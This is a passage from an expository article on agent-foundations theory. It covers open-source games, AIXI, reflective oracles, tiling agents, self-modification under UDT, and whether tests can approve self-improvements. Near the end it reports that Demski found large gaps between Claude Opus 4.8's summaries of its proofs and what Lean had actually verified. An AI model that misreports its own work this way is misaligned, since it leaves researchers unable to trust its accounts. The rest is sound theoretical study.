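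If all the programs receive the same random numbers, they can reach any payoffs available to players who coordinate their strategies, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit them to. Without shared random numbers, cooperation can fail. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. The first pirate can run off with 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

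Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4 and makes the same choice every time a given opponent simulates it. Each opponent detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. They both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate averages at least 10.75 pieces. If the opponents run off instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based method can achieve all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers.

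This problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where the two actions affect each payoff separately. A player gets 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates.

### Parameters instead of programs

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces source code with numbers, which makes the theory easier to connect to systems that learn by adjusting parameters. Player 1 chooses a parameter θ₁ and player 2 chooses θ₂. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter.

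Suppose both parameters start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ by a tiny amount h, its own probability of cooperating rises by h/4 and its opponent's by γh/4, so its payoff changes by (2γ − 1) × h/4. A selfish learner that improves its payoff in small steps therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2 and towards defection if γ is below 1/2.

Moving towards cooperation does not guarantee a stable outcome. Suppose the parameters range from −5 to 5 and γ = 0.6. If both players choose 5, they almost always cooperate and get about 2 each. A player who switches to −5 then cooperates only 12% of the time, while the opponent still cooperates 88% of the time, so the switch raises the player's payoff to about 2.64. With γ = 1.5, the same switch would lower the payoff to about 0.23, and both players choosing 5 is an equilibrium.

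The advantage over proofs is that players can use ordinary gradient methods without analysing or running each other's code. But in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues consider it impractical to feed one large network's weights into another, partly because different weights can produce the same behaviour. They have language models read and write strategies as source code instead.

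A more basic weakness is that the players don't choose the coupling, γ. With γ = 1.5, a player who picks −5 against an opponent's 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, because the rule makes it respond to the opponent. Nobody in this game can submit DefectBot, whereas FairBot has to handle opponents that ignore it. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn the coupling. The networks learned to cooperate when it started at 1.5, but not reliably when it started at zero.

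## Agents that model agents as powerful as themselves

FairBot needs to read its opponent's source code. An agent without that code has to learn from experience what others will do, and a Bayesian agent can learn only what its hypotheses include. AIXI averages over programs that could be its environment, so it has trouble with a world that contains a second AIXI.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. For any predictor program, we can write a second program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs whichever bit has the lower predicted probability, or 0 if the two are equal. The second program's output is a computable sequence, but the predictor never gives its next bit a probability above 1/2. Solomonoff's prior does learn to predict every computable sequence, so no program can compute its predictions.

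AIXI's choices are even harder to compute. A program can approximate Solomonoff's prior from below, with estimates that rise towards the true values, and AIXI's hypotheses are the environments that a program can approximate in this way. But AIXI also has to determine which action has the higher expected reward, and rising estimates never settle that, because the lower estimate may still rise above the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses.

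If a Bayesian agent gives the true environment a positive prior probability, its predictions about the whole future converge to the correct ones with probability 1. This theorem does not require the environment to stay the same over time, so the environment can include other agents that are still learning. The theorem does not apply when the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. In that case, AIXI might still predict its counterpart well, but this is not guaranteed.

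The list of hypotheses has to contain, from the start, the strategies that are best for players who use that list. Adding the missing agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem. If we add the first player's strategy to the second player's hypotheses, the second player's beliefs change, and so does its best strategy. We then have to add that new strategy to the first player's hypotheses, which changes the first player's best strategy again.

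### Treating actions as data

One fix is to let a single program generate the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It predicts the next observation given its latest action, and each action shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it.

In one very simple test environment, the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. AIXI's usual mixture includes this environment with some fixed weight, so the probability the mixture assigns to all the rewards so far never falls below that weight. Under joint AIXI's mixture, this probability falls to 0 for some infinite sequence of actions, and joint AIXI never fully learns that the reward copies the action.

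The mixture loses probability to programs that stop producing output. Suppose we rescale the predictions at every step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the probability of the correct observation then tends to 1 in any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. So in the copying example, joint AIXI keeps giving substantial probability to the history ending, rather than to the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works for environments with chance events, but the question is open.

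The harmful actions in the copying example follow no computable pattern. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose these. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee without showing that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice.

### Reflective oracles

An agent could consider worlds that contain its equals if the programs in its hypotheses were as powerful as the agent. One way to make programs more powerful is to give them an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions they couldn't settle by computing. A halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program halts. It can't do this for every program that uses the halting oracle, since such a program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. Answering questions about those programs takes a stronger oracle, programs that use the stronger oracle require one that is stronger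 still, and so on without end.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this hierarchy. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle. The programs may also toss coins. A query consists of a program M, an input x and a fraction p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if, for every M and x, there is a number q that meets three conditions:

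- q is at least the probability that M outputs 1 on x, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 on x.
- If p is below q, the oracle answers yes.
- If p is above q, the oracle answers no.

If p equals q, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of a yes.

When M always halts with output 0 or 1, q must be the exact probability that M outputs 1. When M may run forever, the oracle can divide the leftover probability between 0 and 1 in any way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to more than two outputs, with one q for each output and all the q values adding up to 1.

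Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If q is above 1/2, the oracle answers yes, so M always outputs 0 and q must be 0.
- If q is below 1/2, the oracle answers no, so M always outputs 1 and q must be 1.
- If q is 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. M outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no, so a no must have probability 1/2.

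Only the third case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss. If the query used 0.3 instead of 1/2, q would be 0.3 and the oracle would answer yes with probability 0.7.

A program can find q to any desired precision by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. A random answer can't exclude q from the range, because it occurs only when p is exactly q, which is then an endpoint of both halves. But no finite number of queries can confirm that q is exactly 1/2. Similarly, an agent under the reflection principle knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly.

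### Why a reflective oracle exists

The original existence proof uses a fixed-point argument, like the proof for the reflection principle. A candidate assigns a probability of answering yes to every query and a number q to every program and input. The answer probabilities determine how often each program outputs 0 and 1, which gives a range for its new q. The old q determines the new answer to a query with threshold p, which is yes if p is below q, no if p is above q, and yes with any probability if they are equal. A candidate is a reflective oracle if its own values are among the new values these rules allow.

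A version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many quantities shows that such a candidate exists. The theorem requires any average of two permitted replacements to be permitted, which holds because the permitted values always form intervals. It also requires limits of permitted replacements to be permitted, which holds because a run that halts makes only finitely many queries. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.6, almost all of that probability comes from runs below some length, so a small enough change in the relevant answers cannot lower the probability far below 0.6. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at p = q, a program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer would leave no fixed point.

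This argument gives no method for finding an oracle. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. As with limit-computable probabilities for arithmetic, the user can't tell how close the current guess is. Other reflective oracles are much harder to approximate, because the q's for programs that run forever can encode any information. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over sequences is computable using some reflective oracle.

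### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' theorem and plays the best response. Kalai and Lehrer showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, if these beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that the beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others really use.

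It is difficult to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class consists of strategies that cooperate until some round t or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies will do best with another of them, perhaps one that defects a round earlier. The class of all strategies is too large because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive probability.

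Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed the class of all strategies that a program can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle. The class contains every computable strategy. It is also countable, and a program can list its members, because the oracle turns even a program that sometimes fails to halt into a complete strategy.

Wyeth and colleagues show that the class contains the best responses too. To compare two actions with expected values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, a player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and 0 otherwise. The player then queries the oracle on whether this probability is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is fine. Approximating the two values could never confirm an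 exact tie, but the player doesn't need to know whether there is one.

A weighted mixture of all the strategies in the class also belongs to the class. Each player can therefore use this mixture as its beliefs about every opponent and compute a best response, which is also in the class. So every player assigns positive probability to the strategies the others use.

Several theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that no class can meet four conditions at once in certain games. One condition is that, for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomising one would make with at least some minimum probability. The oracle class breaks this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on the list would do and does the opposite. If the t-th program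 is deterministic, it therefore makes a move in round t that this strategy would never make in that round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that a rational player randomises only if two actions are exactly equal in value, and that adding small random amounts to the payoffs makes exact ties extremely unlikely. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their payoffs are computable, which rules out arbitrary random amounts. The oracle can also create exact ties through the probabilities it fills in for programs that don't halt.

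### What the players converge to

Wyeth and colleagues prove that, in infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs, these Bayesian players meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. For any margin ε, after some time their play closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had suggested this result without proving it.

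In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care almost only about the current round choose heads and tails about equally often. Each player takes the better action, and the randomness comes from how the oracle breaks ties. The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents does not guarantee these frequencies.

The results for unknown games cover any computable game, including a single endless game in which players see different things and don't initially know that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players may fail in these games because they judge exploring too dangerous. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If every player does this, the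 probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable.

This standard compares a player only with the best it could do from its present position, so a player that has ruined its prospects by exploring can still count as playing optimally. All the players must also use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, although they suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

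### Predicting one's own policy

AIXI plans by considering every action it might take up to its horizon. In 2023, Elliot Catt and co-authors proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its later actions instead. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will later act as the second mixture predicts.

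Suppose going right earns a reward of 0.6, while going left leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI goes left, because it plans to take the 1. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives a 50% chance that it would take the 1, going left is worth 0.5, so it goes right. Once the self-model has learned from other situations that Self-AIXI takes the larger reward 90% of the time, going left is worth 0.9, so it goes left. In effect, the self-model learns to predict behaviour based on one step of planning, and choosing the best action given those predictions amounts to two steps. The self-model can then learn to predict that behaviour, which gives three steps, and so on. Catt and co-authors proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions.

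One assumption is that the agent's hypotheses about itself include its actual policy. Satisfying this assumption is the grain of truth problem with a single player. Catt and co-authors did not construct a class of policies that satisfies it, but Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective-oracle class does.

Another assumption rules out agents whose self-model is much too pessimistic about what they would do after actions they rarely take. Without it, an agent that always goes right might never learn that it would have taken the 1. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that any class satisfies this assumption, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior violate it. An agent can do without the assumption by planning further and further ahead as time passes, but this loses the simplicity that made Self-AIXI attractive.

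### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI uses its actions to update its beliefs about its own policy and its observations to update its beliefs about the environment, so neither set of beliefs affects the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) replaces these two sets of beliefs with a single mixture over universes, each of which gives a probability to every possible history of actions and observations. The agent updates this mixture on both its actions and its observations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it, so its action counts as evidence about which universe it is in. The mixture must give every action a positive probability, because conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability.

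The two kinds of agent differ only if the prior links policies to environments. Let w(λ) be the prior probability of a universe λ that combines policy π with environment ν, and let w(π) and w(ν) be the total prior probabilities of π and ν. The theory measures the functional similarity between the agent and its environment as

log [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

Suppose w(π) and w(ν) are both 0.1. If the agent treats them as independent, their combination λ has probability 0.01 and the similarity is 0. If w(λ) is instead 0.05, the similarity is log 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the similarity is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves just like one that keeps two separate mixtures.

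Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, so it always gives some extra weight to universes that contain similar agents. Two unrelated strategies of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, while one such strategy and an instruction to copy it take little more than 1,000.

### Cooperation between copies

The theory's main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is drawn independently from some prior. They have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move.

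With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and the other agent's cooperation raises it by 2. If the other agent is a copy, it will make the same move. Otherwise, the agent's move provides no evidence about what the other agent will do. If c is the current probability that the other agent is a copy, cooperating raises the expected payoff by 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates if c is above 1/2.

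Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. After rounds of mutual defection, Bayes' theorem gives c = α / (α + (1 − α) × m). Suppose α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first four rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | c | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Defect |
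| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

From the fifth round on, both agents cooperate forever. But if the strategy of always defecting had a prior probability of 0.2, m could never fall below 0.2, c could never exceed 0.36, and the agents would defect forever. A preference for short programs doesn't determine which outcome occurs, because it favours both copies and simple strategies such as always defecting.

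*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls both outcomes subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about what its actions are evidence of, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The paper's central theorem is that in infinitely repeated games, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. If they also share the same mixture, their play approaches an equilibrium in which they all use the same standard to judge what would follow from each action.

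The guarantee is much weaker in general games, where agents must also learn their rewards and may not see everything. In these games, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent may be convinced that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, and because it never departs, it never finds out otherwise. Garrabrant's agent keeps taking the $5 for the same reason. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how well agents do from the fact that they have reached such an equilibrium.

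Agents with separate beliefs about themselves and their environment can also learn to cooperate in general games, by wrongly believing that their move causes the other player's. The embedded agent has a better reason to cooperate, because it treats its move only as evidence of the other player's. But it still follows a form of evidential decision theory, so it would presumably also pay the researcher in the scandal example. The team chose this rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because language models also predict actions and observations together. They considered functional decision theory too hard to formalise in this setting.

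The theory can use a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to ensure that the beliefs contain a grain of truth. The inductor is a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than p. The team proves that such a mixture exists and that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe it includes. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not add arbitrary probabilities for programs that never halt. But all agents must share one prior, and each program must limit its queries in advance, so the agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

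### Unlimited computation

All these agents can do any finite calculation before they act. An agent with a reflective oracle can learn whether a remote digit of pi is even by asking about a program that outputs 1 if the digit is even. That program halts, so one query gives the right answer, however long the calculation would take. The agent therefore has none of the ordinary logical uncertainty that computable logical inductors are meant to handle. It can still be uncertain about programs that never halt. If a program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and outputs 1 when it finds one, the oracle may answer yes even though the search never ends.

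Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computation a serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and the main one. They don't know how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself, since it has no use for faster hardware or a better algorithm. But they point out that if the oracle is limit-computable, a program can approximate the agent's choices better the longer it runs, which nobody has shown for the original AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues add that people who reason about each other's reasoning have to stop somewhere, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of where they stop. They find it at least "distantly plausible" as a model of human beliefs.

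*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its agents as an ideal for practical systems to approach. Such an ideal can show that agents can consistently predict each other, which was in doubt before 2015. But limit-computability gives no bound on the error at any given time, so a real agent can't use these results to decide how far to trust its prediction of an equally powerful agent when it has to act. It also can't use them to work out where in the physical world its program is running, because its hypotheses already label which parts of the history are its actions.

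## When an agent can trust its successors

An agent with a reflective oracle can find out what a successor would do in any situation before building it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski points out that this makes trust easy, but that real agents can't look ahead to the result of every computation. Under the Vingean principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its individual actions.

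Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance to make certain kinds of change. A property tiles if agents that have it trust their later selves and successors to keep it, so that the property repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. Many ways of making decisions do not tile. For example, an agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would want to rewrite itself, before the predictor examines its code, so that it takes only one box.

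### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting even an exact copy of itself. Suppose an agent operates a dam above a town and takes an action only if a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), proves that the town will stay dry if the agent takes that action. The agent wants to hand the dam over to a successor that uses the same rule and theory but finds proofs faster. For each action b, let S(b) be the sentence "if the successor takes action b, the town stays dry".

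1. The parent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor takes action b only if it has found a proof of S(b) in T.
2. So if the successor takes action b, □S(b) is true, where □ means provability in T.
3. To conclude that the town stays dry, the parent needs to know that □S(b) implies S(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that □S(b) implies S(b) only if T proves S(b) itself.

The parent therefore can't approve the successor just because the successor acts only on proofs. It would have to prove S(b) separately for every action the successor might take, which is the work it meant to delegate. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle.

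Choosing a theory that proves "□S(b) implies S(b)" for every action would be worse, because by Löb's theorem it would also prove S(b) for every action, including opening all the gates in a storm. The successor could then act on that proof.

### Weaker theories and an unknown number

The parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be PA plus an axiom for each sentence S stating that if T₀ proves S, then S is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because its axioms supply the missing step from "T₉ proves S" to "S is true". That successor can approve one that uses T₈.

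After ten generations, the agent uses T₀ and has no weaker theory left in the sequence to trust. Each generation is also worse at mathematics than its parent, whereas a self-improving agent should get better. For example, T₁₀ proves that T₉ is consistent, but T₉ does not.

Starting with a stronger theory allows a longer line of successors, but the line still ends. Suppose we combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the later theories into one. An agent using the combined theory could approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀ or any other theory in the sequence, but it would have to choose one, and the theories used by later successors would count down from there. We could keep adding axioms to the combined theory, but mathematicians have shown that every countdown through such a hierarchy ends after finitely many steps.

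Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed another workaround, parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same theory. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number. In a simple version, T contains the following axiom for every statement φ about κ:

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

The agent now takes an action if T proves that the town will then stay dry for κ days. Suppose it has checked that today is safe and is deciding whether to hand over to a copy tomorrow. The copy will act only if T proves that the town will stay dry for κ days from tomorrow. If κ is above 0, the axiom implies that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days from tomorrow, which makes κ days including today. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve the copy, which can approve its own copy in the same way.

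If PA proves nothing false, adding the new axiom does not make T prove anything false. When κ is 0, the axiom is true because its condition fails. So everything T proves is true when κ is 0, which makes the axiom true when κ is 1, and so on for every number. An action the agent approves therefore keeps the town dry for any number of days.

A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent never discovers anything about the value of κ, so no generation finds that it is the last. T can't prove that κ is above 0, because it would then prove its own consistency. This limits the goals that the simple version can handle. For example, an agent that must make sure someone presses a button today or within the next κ days can't leave this to a successor, because it can't rule out that κ is 0.

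The agents discussed so far accept any action that they can prove is good enough. Those in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) aim a little higher. They start with a fallback policy and depart from it only for an improvement, although they don't look for the best possible policy. Soares shows that these proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in environments described by causal graphs with a particular structure.

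Demski has lost interest in this approach. He writes in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* that proving a safety condition for every action seems worse than proving that the system as a whole is safe, and that results for agents that use probabilities need "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

### Why probabilities avoid the obstacle

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If we replace "T proves S" with "my probability for S is at least 0.9", the theorem would become the claim that any agent certain of "if my probability for S is at least 0.9, then S" is also certain of S.

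Let S be the sentence 0 = 1. The agent is certain that S is false. If it also knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can be certain that its probability for S is below 0.9. It can then be certain of "if my probability for S is at least 0.9, then S", because the condition is false, without being certain of S. The same argument fails in PA, because PA can't prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

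Löb's proof fails for probabilities at the step that uses P3, which says that whatever is provable is provably provable. In the probabilistic version, the sentence L is "if my probability for L is at least 0.9, then S". An agent that obeys the reflection principle knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny margin. If its probability for L is exactly 0.9, it can't be certain that this probability is at least 0.9. The rest of the argument then shows only that S follows if the probability of L is slightly higher, such as 0.9001. This is weaker than L, so the agent can't conclude that L is true.

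This removes an obstacle to trust but doesn't show how to build an agent that trusts its successors. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky warned that solving the problem would also require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Logical inductors later provided computable probabilities that approximately describe themselves.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that the failure of Löb's theorem also prevents some results about proof-based agents from carrying over directly, including the argument by which two FairBots cooperate. One possible replacement for the theorem is the Payor lemma, which states that if ⊢ □(□S → S) → S, then ⊢ S. The proof starts from the fact that S implies □S → S. By P1 and P2, □S therefore implies □(□S → S), which implies S by assumption, so ⊢ □S → S. P1 then gives ⊢ □(□S → S), and the assumption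 gives ⊢ S. The proof does not use P3, the step that causes trouble for probabilities.

### An updateless agent that leaves itself alone

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) already does what it would have wanted to commit to, so it should have no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this.

An action is self-modifying if it fixes how the agent will respond to other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. Given a policy π, the effective policy eff(π) replaces each self-modifying action with its counterpart and then chooses the responses that the modification would have forced. It behaves exactly as π does, without any self-modification.

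Their first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective policy. A fair world may punish agents for walking east, since they could walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. They prove that in a fair world UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

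1. Let π be any self-modifying policy.
2. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so removing self-modification again changes nothing, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by one that is equally good and involves no self-modification.

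But this agent never has to trust a later self to work anything out, so the theorem tells us little about trust.

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and may be unsure how it will respond to other observations, so it can have a good reason to modify itself. In the game with red and green buttons, an agent that expects its other self to press red would like to force it to press green. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions, considered alone, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. By fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. By the new assumption, every action in the effective policy looks at least as good as the corresponding action in the actual policy, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied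 with this theorem too, because it gets trust from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### Trusting a choice before making it

The third theorem is about a UDT 1.0 agent that reasons about how its later self will choose. It replaces the assumptions of the second theorem with five others.

- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force a further self-modification.
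- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** forcing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will select.
- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the response its later self selects will also be the best one to combine with its best ordinary action now.
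- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent expects at least as much from "my later self will take whichever action belongs to the best combination" as it would if it knew which action that was.

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)

Suppose an action would force the agent's later self to do a′. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to force a′ when the later self would do a′ anyway. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any response later. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it knows only that its later self will do its part in the best combination. By Action Coordination, the later self will do its part just by following the UDT 1.0 rule, which the agent already knows the later self will follow. So some ordinary action is at least as good as the self-modifying one.

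This result respects the Vingean principle better than the others because the agent doesn't have to know what its later self will do. But the agent does have to know, or overestimate, how well that self will do. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

Suppose an agent will choose between three investments tomorrow. It expects $90 if it chooses C and less if it chooses A or B. It knows that it will choose whichever has the highest expected value, but it hasn't connected these facts and expects only $75 from tomorrow's choice. The agent would pay up to $15 to force itself to choose C, although it would have chosen C anyway. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least $90 from tomorrow's choice.

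An agent that expected $1,000 from tomorrow's choice would also satisfy the assumption. It would see no reason to change its later self, even if that self was about to make a serious mistake. So the theorem gives conditions under which an agent doesn't want to modify itself, but they don't guarantee that it is right to trust itself.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε. Because the proof uses the assumption only once, the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. In the example, ε is $15. The agent would stop wanting to modify itself only if ε shrank to zero as the agent learned, at a rate that held for all the possible modifications together. Assuming that this happens is not enough, because a theory of logical uncertainty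 should explain how an agent can estimate the value of its later choices.

The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The reflection principle allows this without contradiction, but no program can compute the probabilities that satisfy it. The agent can also change only one response at a time, whereas rewriting a real program could change all of them. Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to weaken this restriction, but not to remove it for agents that learn from experience. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

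### When one logical inductor should trust another

A logical inductor defers to its own later prices, with a continuous threshold to deal with paradoxical sentences. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system has to judge the beliefs of a different reasoner, which may have learned from different data. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research training programme in AI safety, describes a project that models this with two logical inductors, one representing humanity's scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI's. The question is when one should trust the other.

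Demski and Anson Berns worked on this in 2026, starting from a standard for deference that philosophers developed for ordinary probabilities. Under this standard, Alice trusts Bob about a quantity if, for any number t, learning only that his estimate was at least t would leave her own estimate at least t as well. For example, if she learned only that Bob's estimate of a bridge's maximum load was at least 40 tonnes, her own estimate would also be at least 40 tonnes. If this holds for every quantity, Alice expects to do at least as well by letting Bob choose for her as by choosing herself. Demski and Berns adapted the standard to logical inductors and looked for ways to build an AI that would meet it. Demski concentrated on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

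They did most of the mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, and had it check the proofs in Lean. Demski warned that he had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the theorems. He had several times found large gaps between the model's summaries and what Lean had verified, and he expected to find more. A correct proof also can't show that a theorem's assumptions describe a real relationship between people and AI.

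Demski also listed limitations of the model. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and are not updateless. It also does not account for self-fulfilling prophecies, which are predictions that come true because they were made. The last limitation matters for trust because an AI could predict everything accurately and still lead people who act on its predictions to a bad outcome.

### What no test of proposed updates can decide

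An agent could use an automatic test to approve or reject each proposed update instead of reasoning about its successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test can approve every improvement and nothing else.

We can represent agents as programs and give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has the higher score. Let p be a program that outputs 0. For any test that always either approves or rejects a proposed replacement, we can use quining to write a program q that runs the test on the proposal to replace p with q. If the test approves q, q outputs 0, so the replacement is not an improvement. If the test rejects q, q outputs 1, so the test has rejected an improvement.

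The problem remains even if a search program only has to return one improvement when there is one, and can read the code of whatever generates the proposals. The generator can propose a program q that outputs 0 if the search returns q and 1 otherwise, and make all its other proposals copies of p. The search then fails whatever it does, because q is an improvement only if the search doesn't return it.

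Randomness doesn't help either. If a test tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could go through all possible tosses and return the more likely verdict, and would therefore be a perfect test. Keeping the test's code secret makes it harder to find a program that defeats the test, but such a program still exists. The theorems do not apply to tests that consult a person.

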